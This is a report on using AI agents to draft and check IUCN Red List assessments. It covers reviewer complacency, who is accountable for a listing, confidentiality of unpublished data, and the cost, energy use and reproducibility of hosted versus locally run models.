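Trainees could also rely on the assistant so heavily that they never learn to do assessments themselves. IUCN allowed AI in the exam in late 2025, and a cheap model can now pass it, so a certificate no longer shows that its holder can apply the criteria unaided. Today's trainees will also review other people's assessments later. It seems wise to have them complete several assessments by hand, including the calculations and location counts, before they use an assistant, and to have them go through their reasoning with an experienced assessor.

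### Why few earlier tools reached assessors

Researchers had been trying to automate parts of the Red List for two decades before anyone gave the exam to an AI agent, but most of their work never affected an assessment. Cazalis and colleagues reviewed 98 studies published between 2001 and June 2021. In just under half, researchers tried to predict species' categories, and in the others they looked for traits associated with extinction risk.

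One reason was that 73 of the 98 studies linked species' characteristics directly to categories without applying the criteria, and an assessor can't publish a category justified only by a model. The other 25 estimated quantities that assessors need, such as range size or habitat loss, but some of these results were also unusable because the researchers had misread the guidelines.

Researchers also had different interests from assessors. A sophisticated new model is easier to publish than a simple tool that shows how much forest a species' range has lost. About three-quarters of the studies covered amphibians, reptiles, birds or mammals, although fishes, invertebrates, plants and fungi needed more help. Many methods required detailed data that nobody had collected, or programming skills that volunteers lacked. Few connected to IUCN's database, so assessors would have had to copy the results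 by hand.

Assessors did adopt some tools. By June 2021, 8,921 assessments had cited GeoCAT, a web page that measures a species' range from location records. It does a routine job that many assessors need, and they can use it without programming. Assessors had also used the Freshwater Mapping Application in many assessments, but at the time of the review nobody was paying to maintain it.

sRedList avoids several of these problems. Assessors tested it during development, it requires no programming, and its results go straight into IUCN's database. In 2024 its developers expected IUCN's official training course to feature it. They also chose not to have it assign categories, so assessors can change any estimate and decide for themselves.

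Language models remove another barrier, since an assessor can ask for help in ordinary words. The best ones also apply the criteria accurately when given the guidelines, which many earlier tools failed to do. But they could be harder to maintain, because companies replace their models every few months. A new model may make different mistakes, so somebody would have to retest the assistant after each change.

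A gap remains between researchers and practitioners. Madhavapeddy reports that several conservation journals quickly rejected the exam paper as outside their scope, although one editor suggested changes and the team is preparing to resubmit it. It helps that Steven Bachman, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on GeoCAT and sRedList, tools that assessors use.

### Keeping reviewers careful

Reviewers may trust a draft too readily because it reads well, or because an assistant has already checked it. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 70% of errors of judgement, such as a badly chosen pattern of decline, and an assistant catches 30%. If they work independently, together they catch:

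1 − (0.30 × 0.70) = 79%

Now suppose the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 40% of the errors. Together, the reviewer and the assistant would catch 58%, which is less than the reviewer caught when working alone. The assistant would have made the assessments less reliable even though it found real errors.

The percentages are invented, but a Red List Authority could measure the real ones. Its coordinator could put known mistakes into a few practice drafts and count how many of the mistakes reviewers catch with and without the assistant's report. In normal work, reviewers could write down their own concerns before they open the report. This would take a little longer but keep the two checks separate.

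More drafts could also overwhelm the reviewers. If each review took three hours, 18,000 reassessments a year would need 54,000 hours of review, or about 30 full-time jobs. Much of that work would fall to volunteers, and the drafts would then go to what Akçakaya and colleagues call a "small and overstretched" Red List Unit. An assistant could shorten each review by finding simple errors early, but a group that also uses AI for drafting should probably produce only as many drafts as its reviewers can handle.

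Cazalis and colleagues expected automated methods to support assessors without reducing their role, and warned that they wouldn't replace funding for fieldwork, workshops and paid assessors. That still holds for language models. An agent may help a volunteer finish a draft in an evening, but it can't find out whether a lizard species still lives in a forest that nobody has surveyed since 2014.

### Who answers for a listing

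A wrong category can leave a species without legal protection or misdirect scarce money. Someone has to be able to explain and correct the listing, and an AI agent can't take on that responsibility. IUCN can keep its current division of work between the assessor, the independent reviewer and the Red List Unit. The assessor should be responsible for every estimate in the draft, including those from a model, and a second AI agent shouldn't count as the independent reviewer.

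Assessments should also record which model the assessor used, for which steps, and what the assessor did about its warnings. Assessors already cite GeoCAT, so this would be a small addition. If a model turned out to often confuse locations with subpopulations, the Red List Unit could find and recheck the assessments that used it.

Akçakaya and colleagues, who include several IUCN staff, give some idea of how people at IUCN view automation. One of them is Craig Hilton-Taylor, whom the student's December 2025 note names as head of the Red List Unit. They consider the mix of automated analysis and expert judgement a strength of the Red List, and want to use automation while weighing its opportunities against the benefits of expert-led workshops. Their examples are satellite images, mapping tools, models of where species live, and sRedList, and don't include language models. Their paper is a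 journal review, not an official IUCN policy on AI.

If an AI assistant prepared a polished draft assessment and the organisers then cancelled the workshop to save money, the assessor might never hear what local people know but haven't written down. The organisers could instead use the assistant before the workshop to collect papers and list the doubtful points, which would leave the experts more time to discuss them.

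## Where to run the model: data security, cost and energy

An assessor who wants an agent to check the invented orchid's draft can send the text to a company's data centre or run an open-weight model on an office computer. Weisz and colleagues suggest local hosting where "data security or sustainability concerns" rule out an outside provider. Security is a fairly strong reason to host locally, and energy use is a weaker one. The local model also makes more mistakes, which take up assessors' time.

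### What each option requires

To use a hosted model, an assessor needs an account, an internet connection and some money. The provider buys the hardware and keeps it running.

Running a model locally takes more work, because someone has to download the weights, install the software that runs them, connect the agent's tools and fix whatever breaks after an update. The computer also needs enough memory to hold the whole model. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), a test of agents on hospital tasks, used a local Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, storing each parameter in 4 bits.

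At 4 bits per weight, the model's weights take up about 13.5 GB, compared with 54 GB at the more usual 16 bits. Compression can reduce accuracy, so a group should test the compressed version it plans to use.

A university, a company or IUCN itself could also run an open-weight model on a shared server and let specialist groups log in, though whoever runs the server could still see the data. A shared server would suit volunteers who can't maintain their own software, and it can hold a larger model than a desktop. *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (2026) tested hosted models on environmental mapping tasks, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 achieved 93% of Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at less than a tenth of the cost per case.

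### Which Red List data are sensitive

IUCN's rules of procedure for 2017–2020 include a policy on unpublished data. Before a draft has passed its consistency checks, only the people who supplied its data, the reviewers and the data managers may see it. After the checks, project partners and some others can ask for access. Outside organisations, commercial or not, get no access until publication, and nobody who receives unpublished data from IUCN may pass it on. Contributors can also insist that IUCN release nothing before publication.

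The policy deals with people who want to use the data and doesn't mention software that processes a draft on an assessor's behalf. Read literally, it could forbid sending a draft to Anthropic or OpenAI, or even emailing one through a commercial mail service. The Red List Unit could settle this by stating which services assessors may use.

A separate policy covers location data that could harm a species if published. IUCN normally publishes all its data, and a Red List Authority must justify withholding any. The policy generally applies to Endangered and Critically Endangered species that are listed under criterion C or D, have high economic value, are threatened by trade, and have important sites that an internet search wouldn't reveal. The website may then show only the countries where the species lives, or no map at all.

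Suppose collectors would pay well for the invented orchid. The policy could cover it if IUCN listed it as Endangered under C2a(i). A listing based only on B2 would fall outside the general rule, even though collectors could dig up the orchid just as easily. Assessors deciding what to send to a provider should therefore consider the harm a leak could do, whichever criterion the species meets. *Current Best Practices for Generalizing Sensitive Species Occurrence Data* (Chapman 2020) gives guidance on making sensitive localities less precise before sharing them.

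Licences can impose further limits. A contributor may let IUCN use a map for an assessment but not repost it, and that permission may not cover uploading the map to an AI company.

In 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms for business customers ruled out training on customers' inputs without their agreement, and both companies normally deleted inputs sent through their programming interfaces within about 30 days. Their terms for personal accounts gave them more freedom to train on conversations unless the user opted out, so a volunteer's personal chatbot account is poorly suited to confidential drafts. Providers revise their terms often, so a project should check the current contract before sending anything.

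Many checks don't need the sensitive details. An agent could find all three problems in the orchid draft from the listing, the rationale and the totals, without the coordinates. Removing the coordinates protects the plants, but the rest of the draft is still unpublished.

Running the model locally avoids sending the draft to a provider, but the agent's tools can still leak information. If the agent can search the web, it might include the name of a secret site in a query. For sensitive species, the assessor should turn off web access and give the agent a folder of documents instead.

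### The price of checking 10,000 drafts

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5. A hosted Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a well-equipped desktop, costs $0.25 and $2 respectively.

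Suppose an agent processes 100,000 input tokens per draft, including the guidelines and everything it rereads at each step, and writes 5,000. With no discount for repeated text, one check by Claude Sonnet 5 would cost:

(0.1 × $2) + (0.005 × $10) = $0.25

For the desktop, suppose each check takes five minutes, the computer draws 140 watts and electricity costs $0.30 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The totals for 10,000 drafts would be:

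| | Claude Sonnet 5, hosted | Qwen 35B, hosted | Open-weight model on one desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per draft | $2,500 | $350 | $35 for electricity |
| Five attempts per draft | $12,500 | $1,750 | $175 for electricity |
| Running time, one attempt | depends on how many run at once | depends on how many run at once | 35 days |
| Running time, five attempts | depends on how many run at once | depends on how many run at once | 174 days |

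The token counts are guesses, and the hosted prices could be too high. The agents in the radiology test cost between 1.8 and 7.6 cents per case through providers, or $180 to $760 for 10,000 cases, though checking a full assessment probably involves more reading. Claude Opus 5 may cost more than Sonnet, and at 2.5 times the price, one attempt per draft would cost $6,250.

The desktop's total leaves out the price of the computer. A group that had to buy one for $5,000 would need to check about 160,000 drafts, almost the whole Red List, before it saved money compared with the hosted Qwen model. Compared with Claude Sonnet 5, it would break even after about 20,000 drafts. A group that already owns a suitable computer avoids this expense but still needs someone to set up the agent.

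### Whether a desktop uses less energy

A data centre can process many people's requests on the same chips at once, which spreads the electricity use across those requests, whereas a desktop usually handles one request at a time.

*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) compares local and cloud models on tasks about cause-and-effect diagrams. Large open-weight models on a Mac Studio used 5.9 to 10.3 watt-hours (Wh) per query, against about 1.6 Wh for cloud models. The local figures assume a steady draw of 140 watts, and the cloud figure is an estimate from the literature for busy, shared hardware. The models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing hardware.

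*GreenBench* (2026) reports the opposite result for small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. On a Mac with an M4 Pro chip, these models used 0.09 to 0.25 joules per token, at most a tenth of the data-centre figures it cites. But it puts the combined power draw of the chip's processors at only 0.47 watts, which seems too low for running these models. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) estimates that a whole Mac mini with an older chip draws about 40 watts and uses 2.7 joules per token. It also notes that Apple's advantage largely disappears when a server handles many requests together.

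Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, likewise concludes that a desktop usually uses more energy per token than a data centre. Adolf collects estimates of 0.24 to 0.34 Wh for an ordinary chatbot answer, but an agent that reads and rereads long documents needs far more.

On the assumptions above, checking 10,000 drafts once on the desktop would take about 117 kWh. The estimate for a hosted model varies widely with the method used. The cloud figure in the system dynamics test works out at 2 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, or 100 kWh in total. *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* uses a rough 0.40 Wh per 1,000 tokens of any kind, which gives 420 kWh. The 420 kWh figure is probably too high for an agent that rereads the same text, because providers can reuse some of the earlier processing.

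These ranges don't clearly show which option uses less energy, partly because the desktop would run a smaller model than the data centre. If both ran the same model, the busy data centre would probably use less. A small open-weight model on a shared server may therefore use the least energy.

AI companies publish too little to establish how much energy their closed models use. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) criticise AI labs in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* for their lack of transparency about environmental effects. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models by measuring open models that perform similarly, which is reasonable but indirect.

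Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, roughly the global average, the desktop's 117 kWh would produce 47 kg and the higher hosted estimate 168 kg. A desktop running on hydropower would produce much less, and its owner is more likely to know where the power comes from. These totals exclude emissions from making the hardware. One participant's long-haul flight to an assessment workshop would usually produce several times as much carbon dioxide as the whole batch of checks.

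### What the extra mistakes cost

At the exam's error rates, Claude Opus 5 would make about 40 mistakes in 1,000 comparable decisions, and Qwen3.8 Flash would make about 190. The cloud models also did better than the local ones on the system dynamics test, with pass rates of 83% to 89% compared with 53% to 76%.

Suppose an agent makes 20 checks on each of 10,000 sound drafts, and an assessor spends three minutes dismissing each false alarm:

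| | False alarms | Assessors' time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 8,000 | 400 hours |
| Claude Opus 5, majority vote | 2,000 | 100 hours |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, one attempt | 38,000 | 1,900 hours |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, majority vote | 26,000 | 1,300 hours |

With one attempt per check, Claude Opus 5 would save 1,500 hours. At the assumed price of $6,250, that is about $4 for each hour saved, good value even for a project with little money. Voting would save another 300 hours but add $25,000, or about $83 for each extra hour saved. Repeating only the checks that raised an alarm would cost less.

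On the desktop, voting would save 600 hours for only $140 of extra electricity, but the job would take almost six months instead of five weeks. One desktop could only just complete 18,000 reassessments a year with five attempts each, as this would take about 313 days.

The accuracy gap matters less when someone can quickly check the answer. If the local model flags that the orchid's rationale lists five locations but the database lists eight, the assessor can confirm it in seconds. The gap matters more when nothing in the output would alert the assessor to a mistake, such as when the model doesn't flag that a species might qualify under criterion C.

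A group could run the local model on every draft and send only the difficult, non-sensitive ones to a stronger hosted model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) studies this general approach, known as query routing, as a way to save energy. If a draft can't be sent to an outside server, a local check is the only AI check available, and it may still be worthwhile if the assessor can tolerate the false alarms.

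### Repeating a check years later

Providers often retire models within a few years, while an assessment may stay on the Red List for a decade. A group that reassesses the orchid in 2036 probably won't be able to run Claude Opus 5 again, but it could run an open-weight model if someone had kept a copy of the weights.

Access can also fail much sooner. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The company planned to release the model's weights the following week so other organisations could host it themselves.

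To repeat a check exactly, the group needs the model's weights and the same software, settings, instructions and edition of the guidelines. Even then, the wording of the answer may differ if the model's output is partly random. Saving the agent's full transcript is easier, and it shows what the agent read and did during the check, whichever model it used.

Madhavapeddy described a similar choice at a conservation conference in January 2026. According to *Discussing effective conservation with all the UK Chief Scientists*, conservationists can use ordinary chatbots, which is easier but produces outputs they can't reproduce or trace, or do the harder work of building open systems they can inspect.

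Open weights make a model only partly inspectable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers therefore can't simply look up whether a downloaded model was trained on the published assessments they want to test it on.

### How far behind open-weight models are

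Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

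Those figures are for the largest open-weight models, which most assessors couldn't run at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need roughly 550 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, more than the 512 GB in the Mac Studio from the system dynamics test. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, bases an energy estimate for Kimi K3 on a server that draws about 12.7 kilowatts, the same as about 90 of those Mac Studios.

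Models that can run on a desktop computer are further behind, by roughly a year if Qwen3.8 Flash's exam score is representative. If that gap stays the same, a desktop model could approach Claude Opus 5's current score by late 2027.

A group that needs to keep its data in-house could therefore start with a local model and plan to replace it. The group could test each new model on the same 50 old drafts with known mistakes, which would take a little over four hours at five minutes per draft.
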